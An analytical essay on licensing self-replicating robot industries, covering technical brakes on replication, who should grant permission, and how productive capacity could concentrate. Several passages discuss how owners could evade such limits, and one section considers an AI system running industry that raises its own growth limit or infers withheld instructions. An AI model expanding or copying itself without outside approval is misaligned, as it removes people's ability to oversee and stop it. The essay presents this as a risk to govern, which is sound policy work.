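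Most of this work addressed the risk that a tiny replicator might accidentally escape from a laboratory and feed on the natural world. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources, and they want the law to prohibit any other kind. The Foresight Institute's 2004 guidelines recommend avoiding self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances, because nanotechnology could manufacture what people need without them. That advice is of little use when an industry's owner wants it to replicate. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. A licence would have to restrain an owner with skilled engineers and a financial motive, so each technical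 limit would have to withstand deliberate evasion.

One option is to make the industry depend on a part that only an outside supplier can make, which for robots might be a processor. Freitas and Merkle call this a vitamin architecture. The supplier sends as many processors as the licence allows, and growth stops when they run out. An owner could defeat this by finding a second supplier, learning to make the part, salvaging it from old machines or stockpiling it. With 3,000 spare processors, a site with 1,000 robots could double twice after supplies stopped. The limit reduces output very little while deliveries are regular, and existing robots keep working even if a shipment is late, but the supplier can charge what it likes. It is probably the strongest of the technical limits while closure is low, but it becomes useless once the industry can make the part.

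Another approach is to keep the instructions outside the machines and broadcast them one stage at a time. Similarly, the nucleus of a living cell sends out molecular messages that the cell's protein-making machinery follows, so blocking a message stops the work. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which this cut production of one protein by 98 per cent. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, a short personal note, points out that no robot would then ever hold the whole construction program, so a person could halt replication with an emergency stop at the transmitter.

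But memory is cheap, and an owner could record the broadcast and play it back. An AI system capable of running the industry might also work out the missing instructions. Freitas and Merkle think less abstract instructions are safer, which suggests the transmitter should send individual movements rather than a general order to build a factory. That would remove much of the benefit of intelligent machines. Central control is also less robust and adaptable than local control, so the owner would lose output whenever conditions on site differed from those the instructions were written for.

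The designer must also decide what happens if the signal fails. Freitas and Merkle quote the safety rules for BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, which require a robot's drive and weapons to lose power within one second of losing the remote-control signal. Under the same rule, jamming the regulator's transmitter would not free a factory from control, but every fault in the link would stop production. Applying the rule only to the machines that make other machines would interrupt less production.

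A copy counter, which ends replication after a set number of copies, is a form of what Freitas and Merkle call an embedded veto. Their biological example is genetically modified crops, where built-in systems to prevent crossbreeding had only limited success. A counter must also work across generations. If every machine may make two copies and each copy starts with a fresh counter, the population can grow without end while every machine stays within its limit. The total is limited only if each copy inherits a smaller allowance than its parent had. Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, depicts a similar problem, in which each automatic factory keeps to its own territory but nothing limits the network of factories.

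An owner with access to the controller could reset the counter or replace it. The Foresight Institute recommended in 2000 that designers encrypt a machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. This would stop machines from drifting from their design, but it would not stop an owner who holds the key from writing a new blueprint. A counter doesn't limit production until it runs out, when a working machine has to stop building. The institute also suggested termination dates, which would be more wasteful. If a robot that could last ten years must stop after five, the site has to build twice as many replacements.

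The same guidelines suggest making machines depend on a single artificial fuel. For a factory, the equivalent would be a metered grid connection or a controlled supply of some refined material. A self-sustaining industry could get round an energy limit, because by definition it can build its own power stations. Rationing energy is also an imprecise way to limit growth, because the same electricity can make goods for sale or new machines. Suppose a site uses four fifths of its power for goods and one fifth for growth, and the regulator cuts its supply by a fifth. The owner can make a quarter fewer goods and keep building machines at the same rate, so the public would lose output without any slowdown in growth.

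The simplest limit is to require human approval at set steps. In Sitaker's examples, a person carries finished parts from one machine to another or installs a fuse that the new robot needs to start. A robot could learn to do either job, so the step should require something only the inspector has, such as a code. At a small site that builds 200 robots a year, hour-long inspections would take only five working weeks. At Liuzhou's intended pace of one robot every ten minutes, six inspectors would have to work at once.

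The greater danger is that approval becomes a formality. Blycha and colleagues cite a report on multi-agent systems which found that tired reviewers approve by reflex. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose that no AI system should expand its own capacity or copy itself above a small fixed rate without outside approval. They also propose that no AI system should directly control critical resources such as energy systems. They prove, within an abstract model, that human institutions stay in charge if these limits and a ban on irreversible decisions by AI always hold. But their account of organisations explains why such limits may not last. Human review takes time and money, and competition pushes firms to reduce both. That pressure would be strongest on an inspector whom the licensee pays.

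Sitaker also describes a limit that needs no key or code. If each of two types of machine can make only the other, neither can grow exponentially alone. A regulator could license each type to a different site. An owner defeats this by running both types together, and the main cost is transport. Today's industry already works roughly like this. Bearing factories and lathe factories can't make each other's products, but they trade and both grow. The separation would work only if the regulator also controlled trade between the sites.

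### A licensed site with 1,000 robots

Suppose a site has 1,000 robots, 100 of which wear out during the first year, and a licence to add 200 a year. The licence is ambiguous unless it defines "add". The site may build 300 robots that year if the licence limits net growth, since 100 of them are replacements, but only 200 if it limits all building. The gap widens over time. The table assumes that a tenth of the stock retires every year and that the site always uses its full budget.

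| What the 200 limits | Built in the first year | Stock after one year | Stock after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net growth | 300 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| All building | 200 | 1,100 | about 1,650 |

A limit on all building has the advantage of also capping the total number of robots, which a limit on net growth does not. If 200 may be built each year, growth stops at 2,000 robots, because 200 then retire each year and every new robot is a replacement. But the cap depends on how long robots last. If they last twice as long, it rises to 4,000 without any change to the licence.

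Under either rule, an inspector needs more than a count of robots leaving the production line. The number of robots at the end of a period equals the number at the start, plus those built, bought and moved in, minus those retired, sold and moved out. Retirements are the easiest entry to falsify under a limit on net growth. If the owner reports 100 robots as scrapped but keeps them running in another building, the site has 1,300 robots and its records show 1,200. The inspector would have to see the old machines destroyed, or at least remove a part they can't work without.

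Upgrading causes a different problem. Suppose each of the 300 new robots does 50 per cent more work than an old one. With 900 old robots still running, the site has the capacity of 1,350 old ones, so it has grown by 35 per cent on a licence for 20 per cent. If the licence measured capacity in old-robot equivalents, the owner could build only 200 of the better machines, because 900 + (200 × 1.5) = 1,200. Even that rule would not cover improvements to robots already at work. A software update that made all 1,200 robots in the original count a quarter faster would add the equivalent of 300 more without any being built.

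Repair is even harder to separate from growth. Over two years, technicians might replace the arms, battery, body and controller of 100 robots and record each job as maintenance. If they then refurbished and assembled the old parts, the site would have 100 extra robots that were never recorded as new. One remedy is to define a robot by a single controlled part, such as the processor, and to supply a replacement only when the old one is returned. Under the net-growth rule, the supplier would send 200 processors for expansion and 100 in exchange for returns, and the inspector could count robots from the supplier's records instead of relying on the owner's. This count would not measure how much work each robot does, so the inspector would also have to time a sample of robots on a standard job.

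## Who should give the permission?

Someone has to set the limit of 200 robots a year, appoint the inspector and decide what happens when the licence runs out. Only four published proposals appear to deal directly with who should control machines that can copy themselves, and three of them concern nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule. The Foresight Institute, in its guidelines of 2000, preferred controls that developers impose on themselves. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, proposed in a 2005 lecture that only a treaty organisation should have the right to make self-replicating machines. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, suggested a single global regime for genetic, molecular and information technologies.

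Only *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) deals with large numbers of robots, and it is mainly about AI. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Nobody seems to have proposed that a national licensing agency, a parliament or a host community should give this permission, so the evidence on those candidates comes from other fields.

### The owner, answerable afterwards

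Owners already decide most expansions. A company that wants a second robot factory must obey planning and safety law, but in most market economies no official decides whether it should have more capacity. The owner knows the machines best and can act at once. An owner that must pay for any harm has a reason to be careful.

British machine-safety law works partly this way. *Batteries Not Included*, an account of a discussion among robotics founders, explains that a company with a new kind of robot itself certifies that the product is safe, and the regulator examines its decisions only if something later goes wrong. The founders complained that this leaves them with all the regulatory risk. Their complaint suggests that firms respond to being held responsible afterwards, though some may do so by dropping useful products.

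The Foresight guidelines apply a similar approach to replicators. According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines call for legal liability for misuse, criminal prosecution in some cases, and cheaper insurance for developers who certify that they comply. As an example of successful self-regulation, the guidelines cite the genetic engineering rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. But the institutes paid for much of the research and could withdraw their grants, while an industry that builds its own machines may not need grants.

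Liability also works badly for the largest risks. A court can order a company to pay for poisoning a river, but not easily for coming to make half the world's machine tools, because no single victim has a claim and the company may have broken no law. Insurance is difficult too, because insurers set prices from past losses and a new industry has none. In 1957 private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover for an American nuclear plant. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the operator's liability at the total.

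Some writers object to requiring any permission in advance. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor measure of the risk that machines will run out of control or be hijacked. A missile factory that can't copy itself may well be more dangerous than a network of greenhouses that can. Freitas and Merkle add that people have managed replicators, from horses to bacteria, well for thousands of years. One weakness in this comparison is that a herd of cattle stops growing when the pasture runs out, whereas a self-sustaining industry makes most of what it needs.

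Other objections concern the regulators. The law professor Glenn Reynolds, who compared a ban on nanotechnology with military control and modest regulation, warned that requiring the best available technology slows its development. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, opposes precautionary rules for AI and robotics and doubts that states would comply with global ones. Binder argues that if one American state forbids the robots, the factories will move to a neighbouring one, and that if the United States renounces them while China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. This is a stronger argument against a ban than against a licence, especially one granted quickly, since a firm is less likely to move abroad over a two-month review than over a two-year one.

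Allowing replication without prior permission seems reasonable while closure is low and growth is slow, because suppliers can still hold the industry back and a government has time to react. It becomes hard to defend once the industry doubles every year, because a mistake discovered after three doublings involves eight times as many machines, and their owner has far greater means to resist correction.

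### A national agency

An agency can keep expert staff, compare applicants with one another and refuse permission before anyone builds anything. In *The case for a federal robotics commission* (Brookings, 2014), the law professor Ryan Calo argued for a single American agency for robotics, though he wanted it mainly to advise other agencies, not to issue licences.

Nuclear power is the obvious precedent. Nobody may build or run a power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the applicant pays for the review. The commission took over licensing in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A ministry that wants the world's fastest-growing robot industry would have the same conflict of interest if it also authorised machine replication.

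The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is thorough but slow. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in March 2008 and received its licences in February 2012. An industry that doubled every year would grow about fifteenfold during a review that long. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to decide applications within 18 months, but the industry would still grow 2.8-fold in that time. Reactors are also few, large and fairly similar, whereas an automated industry would include mines, smelters, chip plants and assembly lines.

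That range of plants would be hard for any single agency to oversee. In *Institutional Options for Robot Governance*, Mannes uses studies of bureaucracy to compare the bodies that might oversee robots. He explains that agencies guard their independence and avoid joint ventures and tasks that would divide their supporters. Mining inspectors, energy regulators and competition authorities would each have part of the job, and coordinating them would require attention from senior politicians, who have little to spare. Merging them has drawbacks too. The Department of Homeland Security combined several border and emergency services to prevent terrorism, but many of them also had other duties.

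Mannes thinks that competing interests pull an agency in different directions more often than a single interest captures it. That may be less true of a robotic industry, because its owners would have a lot of money to spend and the people its growth might harm would be scattered. He also compares an agency to a robot vacuum cleaner, which can learn a new room but needs considerable modification to mow a lawn. An agency that learned to assess robot factories might likewise struggle when the industry expanded into mines or power stations.

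Rules that keep an agency fair also make it somewhat slower. Mannes recounts how New York City spent six years and nearly $13 million failing to repair a skating rink, which a private developer then finished for less than $3 million. The law required the city to let every contractor bid for each part of the job and to accept the lowest bid, so that officials couldn't favour their friends. A replication licence would be worth far more than a rink contract, so the agency issuing it would need rules against favouritism that are at least as strict.

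### What happened when India licensed growth

India tried this kind of agency on a large scale for forty years. Under an act of 1951, firms above a certain size needed a licence from the central government to open a factory, make a new product or expand substantially. The act defined substantial expansion mainly as a large increase in "productive capacity", which is close to what a replication licence would limit. The government wanted to steer scarce capital and foreign currency into the industries in its plans.

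Large business houses, family-controlled groups that owned many companies, later faced extra limits. From 1970, a group with assets of at least 200 million rupees needed separate approval to expand by a quarter or more, start a new undertaking or merge. Smaller firms that dominated a market needed the same approval. The government also confined the biggest houses largely to heavy industry.

Parliament had imposed these limits partly because of how the houses had used ordinary licences. In a 1967 review for India's Planning Commission, the economist R. K. Hazari reported that the Birla group had filed many applications for the same products and left many of its licences unused. Officials set a capacity target for each industry, so an unused licence took up room that a rival might have filled. Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai, in *India: Planning for Industrialization* (1970), describe long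 delays and officials who judged applications one at a time with few economic criteria.

Aghion, Burgess, Redding and Zilibotti (2008), in *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, studied what happened when the government removed licensing, using data on registered manufacturing in 16 states from 1980 to 1997. Licensing ended for about a third of industries in 1985 and most of the rest in 1991, so for six years some industries could expand freely while others still needed a licence. Some states had also amended the national law on labour disputes in favour of employers, and others in favour of workers. The researchers compared industries before and after the change, and across states, to test whether the same reform had different effects in different places.

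After India removed an industry's licensing requirement, the industry grew faster in states with pro-employer labour laws than in states with pro-worker ones. The study's method measures that difference well, but it can't measure how much output India as a whole had lost because of licensing. The economist Aditya Bhattacharjea has also criticised the labour-law scoring that the study relies on, which gives very different amendments equal weight.

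The result suggests that abolishing a licence moves growth to wherever the remaining rules are lightest. Labour law would matter little to an industry without workers, but rules on land and electricity might have the same effect. Hazari's findings suggest that a replication licence should lapse if its holder doesn't use it, and that unused permission should count towards any limit on the holder's capacity.

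India's experience is good evidence about the harm of refusing too often, but almost no evidence about the harm of allowing too much. If an Indian official wrongly refused a scooter factory, people waited longer for scooters and a later government could correct the mistake. No scooter factory could have outgrown the state that licensed it. Delay would also set a firm back further in a self-sustaining industry, because growth compounds, so firms would have even more reason than the Birla group to block a rival's application.

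### Parliaments and host communities

A legislature can claim to represent everyone who will live with the result, and it can attach conditions that an agency has no power to impose, such as a public share of the output. In Finland, the government first had to decide that a proposed nuclear plant was good for society as a whole, and the municipality that would host it had to agree. Parliament could then accept or reject the government's decision but not amend it.

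These votes could go either way. Parliament rejected a fifth reactor by 107 votes to 90 in 1993, then accepted one by 107 to 92 in 2002. But a parliament can't debate thousands of factories this way. It might instead vote once a year on how much capacity the country may add, as it votes on a budget, and let an agency divide the total among applicants. Elected members would still make the political choice, while engineers would do the technical work.

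A host community knows things that neither of them does, such as how much water the river can spare in August. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots in hospitals and other workplaces, gives a reason for separate local decisions. It argues that a manufacturer's demonstration that a robot can do a task does not prove that the robot should do it in a particular place, and recommends independent certification followed by authorisation for each site. Similarly, an agency could approve a factory's design and the town could decide whether to host the factory.

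Towns usually accept a factory for the jobs and taxes. A plant that employs nobody can offer only taxes or direct payments, so its owner might have to pay much more. A local veto can protect a town from unwanted industry, but it gives no control over total growth, because each town considers only its own site. If fifty towns each approve one plant, no one has decided whether to allow a network of fifty plants that supply one another and can build a fifty-first.

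### An authority above states

Any national decision affects other states, since industrial capacity is also military capacity. In 1946 the United States proposed to deal with a similar problem by removing the dangerous part of an industry from national control.

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential scientist. Their report, published that March, divided nuclear work into safe and dangerous activities. The dangerous ones were supplying uranium and thorium, producing bomb material in quantity, and making weapons from it. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium, and own and run the plants that made plutonium or separated uranium. States and companies could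 do safe work, such as medical research or running small reactors, under licence.

The consultants had first considered letting nations run the plants and sending inspectors. They rejected this because the same plant could serve a power programme or a bomb programme, so inspectors would have to follow every process closely enough to notice a small diversion. The inspectors would also know less about the plant than the people they were policing, and good scientists wouldn't want the job. If only the authority could run such plants, finding one in anyone else's possession would be enough to prove a violation. The authority's engineers would also keep up with the technology because they would be developing it. The plants were to be spread across many countries, so that a state which seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead and the others would have time to respond.

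Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He left open whether the authority would own the dangerous activities or only manage them, and he added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

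Under each side's plan, the other side would have had to take the main risk first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed part of its industry to a body with a Western majority while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, which already had a bomb project. Historians still disagree about whether different terms could have succeeded. An advocacy coalition led by Rufo Guerreschi now uses the Baruch Plan as the model for an American-Chinese treaty on AI.

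The consultants' argument against relying on inspection applies quite well to replication, because a factory that makes robots for hospitals can also make robots for another factory. Their remedy, ownership by an authority, is much harder to apply. Uranium is rare and few plants could enrich it, but iron ore and sunlight are widely available, and an authority that owned every machine that could help make machines would own most of industry. It might instead own only one essential step, such as making advanced chips, or the first few seeds.

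Rothblatt's treaty organisation, IntelRep, would have similar exclusive rights but would be a business. Every country would receive a small share and could buy more, and she imagines the United States holding 20 to 30 per cent. Three laboratories, in Asia, the Americas and Europe-Africa, would compete with one another. IntelRep would sell its products to members for resale, and Rothblatt suggests that if its exclusive rights were worth $100 billion, a share sale could pay for everything. In return, members would let it inspect firms on their territory and would prosecute anyone who broke its monopoly.

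Rothblatt bases her case on three tests: the technology should most help the worst off, everyone at risk should consent directly or through representatives, and the scheme should pay for its own policing. She also criticises the Foresight guidelines for asking for rules that are both precise and very few, because in her experience as a lawyer, precision makes rules longer. IntelRep would avoid that problem by giving the decisions to one organisation, and it would keep the worst risks in a few visible places. But an organisation that earned money from replication would also be deciding how much of it was safe, which is the conflict that ended the Atomic Energy Commission. A government's signature is also a weak form of consent by the people at risk. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which she modelled IntelRep, worked for decades, but its members privatised it in 2001, after rival satellites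 and undersea cables had ended its dominance.

*Plan A* avoids a single authority. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the agreement would begin with the United States and China, and that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that he offers the plan as a proposal and not a prediction. According to passages quoted in a reader's review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, production of robots and computing hardware could grow at most fourfold a year, and in 2032 the United States would be capped at 80 million robots, with permits costing about $200,000 each.

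A limit of fourfold growth a year is generous, since it allows doubling every six months, twice as fast as Binder's basic estimate for a whole automated economy. Even so, at $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, and a national regulator that could hand them out would be under great pressure from its own industry. Whether other states could detect a lenient regulator depends on verification.

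### Machines in space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The treaty requires companies' activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A firm therefore can't lawfully send a seed to the Moon without its government's authorization, and the government must keep supervising the machines after they land.

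The treaty lets each state set its own standard for giving permission. It doesn't define the "appropriate" state, which could be the one where the company has its headquarters, where the rocket took off or where the machines are registered, so a company might choose the most lenient of them. Other countries can ask for consultations if they expect harmful interference with their own activities, but they can't refuse permission.

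Suppose a company lands a 100-ton seed, like the one in NASA's 1980 study, and the seed builds ten factories out of lunar rock. The government's duty to supervise continues, but Article VI doesn't settle whether its original authorisation covers the new factories or each needs its own. The later conventions on liability (1972) and registration (1975) make this harder, because they attach duties to objects launched into space, and the new factories were built on the Moon. A government could close much of this gap alone by stating in the first authorisation how many factories may follow and requiring the owner to register each one.

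It would have reason to act early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever first builds large solar farms in space or on the high seas could establish a presence that others find hard to challenge, even if its legality is doubtful. *How to make the future better* suggests agreements that take effect only when a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year while the Earth's stood still, the two would be equal in less than seven years.

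Engineers may make the supervision easier. Ellery and Eiben are developing a self-replicating machine for the Moon, and their paper *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes several layers of protection against uncontrolled replication. The first is to centralise mass manufacture so that machines cannot copy themselves. A government could watch one central plant far more easily than a spreading population of machines, if the owner kept to the design.

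### May the system that runs the industry approve its own growth?

An AI system that ran the mines and factories would have more information about them than any official and could decide in seconds. It could reasonably choose which machines to build within a yearly limit that people had already set, but if it could also raise that limit, it would be judging a request from which it stood to gain.

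Shu and Wei, who want outside approval for any AI system that expands its own capacity, give a reason that doesn't depend on bad intentions. If each of N decisions has an independent chance p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, a thousand decisions carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The same arithmetic applies to human decisions, but a fast system would make many more decisions. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. Errors might then be rarer but occur at every site at once.

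They also argue that responsibility becomes harder to trace as machines make more of the proposals. The official who signs remains formally responsible but may no longer understand what the signature allows. This criticism is fair, and it applies to human approval as much as to AI approval. An inattentive official might well do worse than a careful machine from an independent supplier. Shu and Wei's rule doesn't settle whether such a machine's approval would count as outside approval.

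A political argument for keeping people in the process seems stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that dictators still need supporters to run the state. Those supporters can desert them, but AI systems built for obedience would not. The human staff of a licensing office are one more group that can refuse an order.

Existing law requires little human approval of machine replication. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not yet apply, will require the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The high-risk list includes safety components in electricity supply but not decisions to order more robots. Even for systems on the list, Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, which is weaker than requiring their approval. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated,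 every company director must be a human being, but directors may delegate a great deal to software.

The rules are stricter in some countries when the state gives the permission. German administrative law lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. If a replication licence depended on a judgement about safety or about how much capacity the applicant should have, a human official would therefore have to decide the application.

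## Why might productive capacity gather in few hands, and what would follow?

Refusing a licence prevents replication only while the regulator can enforce the refusal. An owner of most of the world's machines could probably decide for itself whether to build more. Nobody is close to owning that many, but capacity is already unevenly distributed. The table combines World Bank figures for manufacturing, counts of new industrial robots from the International Federation of Robotics and steel output from the World Steel Association.

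| Share of world total, per cent | China | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2023 | 29 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 54 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Crude steel produced, 2024 | 53 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Value added probably understates China's physical output, because many Chinese goods are cheap. The robot figures cover only new machines, and China's share of all working industrial robots was lower, at a little over 40%.

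Humanoid production is even more concentrated. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Three Chinese companies made about four fifths of them: AgiBot (about 5,200), Unitree (4,200) and UBTECH (1,000). Other estimates of the total differ by several thousand. These shares are a poor guide to future industrial power, because a few thousand humanoids add almost nothing to a country's capacity and one large factory could change the ranking within a year.

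### How a lead grows

Suppose that an actor with 5 per cent of world capacity doubles it every year, while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent a year. The ratio between them starts at 5 to 95 and rises by a factor of 2/1.03 each year, so the actor reaches half of the world total after t years, where

(5/95) × (2/1.03)^t = 1.

An actor starting with 5 per cent would need 4.4 years. The starting share matters surprisingly little: an actor with 1 per cent would need 6.9 years, and one with America's 17 per cent would need 2.4. The result depends mainly on the assumption that nobody else adopts the technology. If the rest of the world grew by 50 per cent a year, the actor with 5 per cent would need just over ten years.

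If two states both double their productive capacity every year, the fourfold advantage that Binder attributes to a two-year head start stays fourfold. In general, a lead of L years gives a ratio of 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time, so the same head start would give only a twofold advantage if doubling took two years. This assumes that neither state meets a limit. If the leader runs out of good sites and stops growing, the follower catches up two years later.

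The ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's rises if growth itself speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which each economy's size follows e^(t²) and one economy is a year ahead. The ratio is then e^(2t+1), which is about 20 to 1 at t = 1 and about 150 to 1 at t = 2. These figures depend mostly on the exponent, which is an illustration and not an estimate.

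Two actors that start with equal capacity can become unequal if one reinvests more than the other. Suppose one reinvests everything and doubles its capacity every 12 months, while the other reinvests half and doubles every 20 months, Binder's figure. After five years the first has grown 32-fold and the second eightfold, a ratio of 4 to 1. After ten years the ratio is 16 to 1. This assumes that both keep to these rates for a decade, even though one population receives none of the proceeds and the other receives half. Smaller differences in reinvestment take longer to have the same effect. If one owner keeps 80 per cent of each year's new machines for further growth and another keeps 60 per cent, in an industry that would double yearly with full reinvestment, the ratio takes nearly twelve years to reach 4 to 1.

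MacAskill and Moorhouse think an industrial explosion might favour authoritarian states, which can hold consumption down and may be readier to ignore environmental rules. It could then shift power away from democracies, "perhaps decisively". Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that such states could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

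The evidence for an authoritarian advantage is mixed. China saves more than 40 per cent of its national income and the United States less than 20, but South Korea, a democracy, saves about a third. The Soviet Union invested heavily for decades, yet its growth slowed. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) blames this mainly on the difficulty of substituting machines for workers, which meant that each additional machine added less than the last. Full automation would remove that obstacle, though not the waste that comes from planners building the wrong things, so the Soviet slowdown is weaker evidence against an authoritarian advantage than it seems.

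### Parts and software that others need

An actor can also control growth without owning many machines, if everyone needs something that only it can supply. In a world with 1,000 machines, for example, each new machine might need a processor that only one firm can make. The firm produces 1,000 processors a year and sends 800 to its own subsidiary, which starts with 100 of the existing machines. If no machines wear out, the subsidiary has half the total after 16 months, and its share rises towards 80 per cent. Starting with fewer machines would hardly delay this, because the supplier decides who gets the new processors. The advantage lasts until someone else learns to make the part. ASML, a Dutch company, is a real example of a sole supplier, as no one else makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

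*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company or country at the technological frontier might buy up important minerals or sites for power stations before others realise how valuable they will become. Such a company or country might also file patents on an unprecedented scale, although patents, unlike mines, are useful only if courts enforce them.

Control of the AI that runs the robots may matter more than control of any robot part. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that AI agents will take over the work of planners and process engineers, such as deciding what to make, scheduling machines and finding the causes of faults. Training the most advanced models is expensive and only a few organisations do it, so a few suppliers could come to provide the AI that plans much of the world's factory production. A country with many factories that relied on foreign AI would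 then be in a weaker position than one that also had its own AI. If one model directed 60 per cent of the world's robots, its supplier could slow or redirect them without owning any of them.

Zhang connects this with Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather all the local knowledge that production depends on. AI agents might help each factory use its own knowledge better, but if they all relied on the same few models, they could recreate central planning in software. The technology is still too immature to give anyone that kind of control. A survey that Zhang cites found evidence of deployment for only 9.1 per cent of reported industrial agent systems. In one benchmark, a robot-control model trained further for industry succeeded in about 60 per cent of simple grasping tasks and misplaced parts by up to 2.2 centimetres. China's government nevertheless aims to have 1,000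 industrial agents and three to five general-purpose industrial models in use by 2027, partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

### No workers to recruit

Labour now limits how much of the world's industry one owner can run. Several hundred million people work in manufacturing, so a company with 5 per cent of world capacity and average staffing for its size would need something like 20 million employees. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million. A company trying to reach 20 million would have to bid workers away from its rivals, train them and manage them, and they could strike or leave, taking their knowledge to competitors.

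An owner of automated factories would avoid all of this. Growth would depend on machines, energy and sites, and the owner would keep the know-how gained in running the factories. The same applies to countries. Binder points out that a state with few people but a large automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous state without one. Automation would remove a limit on the growth of those already ahead, though it wouldn't put anyone ahead by itself. If some skilled tasks still needed people, the limit would return, and the owners who could attract those people would grow fastest.

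### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson combines several of these mechanisms and argues that a leading country might eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls his conclusions tentative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop it.

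His argument starts from the idea that after full automation, a larger economy may also grow faster. In his simplest model, an economy of initial size Y₀ has the size

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k is a constant. Suppose that one country starts twice as large as another, and that k is such that the larger would reach infinite output in ten years. The smaller would need twenty. Their ratio rises from 2 to 1 at the start to 3 to 1 after five years and 11 to 1 after nine. Real economies would meet physical limits first, but the gap could be very large by then.

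One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the unit that matters may be a trading bloc. If the United States kept its 25 per cent of world output and all other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies.

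He thinks that either America or China could produce more than half of world output by leading in AI. He cites the precedent of Britain, whose share he says rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. (The eightfold rise must apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times America's 25 per cent share would exceed 100 per cent.) The precedent looks weaker on the historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in which Britain's share took from 1500 to 1870 to rise eightfold. Between 1700 and 1870 it roughly tripled, from about 3 to 9 per cent. Tripling the American ratio would bring the United States only to about half of world output.

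No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce its output. Davidson argues that if every country's output fell to a third, the leader would still produce more than half of the world's total, and a fast-growing economy would soon recover. But there is no reason to expect equal losses. A country with 60 per cent of world output but no chip-printing machines could lose more than the country that makes them. Davidson's alternative, in which the leader slowly reduces its dependence on trade, seems more plausible, though it also gives other countries time to reduce theirs.

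He regards imitation as the most serious objection. An American AI company could earn a great deal by helping German firms use their existing factories to build robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. Since most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, he expects most manufacturing to take place abroad even if America leads in AI. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. He thinks a government might do that if a small group seized power, or if a bloc of allies tried to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

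The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 51 of 100 equal owners form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited to join the first bloc has a reason to refuse. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

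He also asks whether one company could come to own more physical capital than the rest of the world combined. If it started with $1 trillion and had a nine-month monopoly on advanced AI, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion, to pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He originally thought such fast growth unlikely but later found it more plausible, assuming that AI would first improve very rapidly through software alone. If its capital doubled once a year, the company would need almost nine years, even if everyone else's capital didn't grow.

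### Why leaders lose their place

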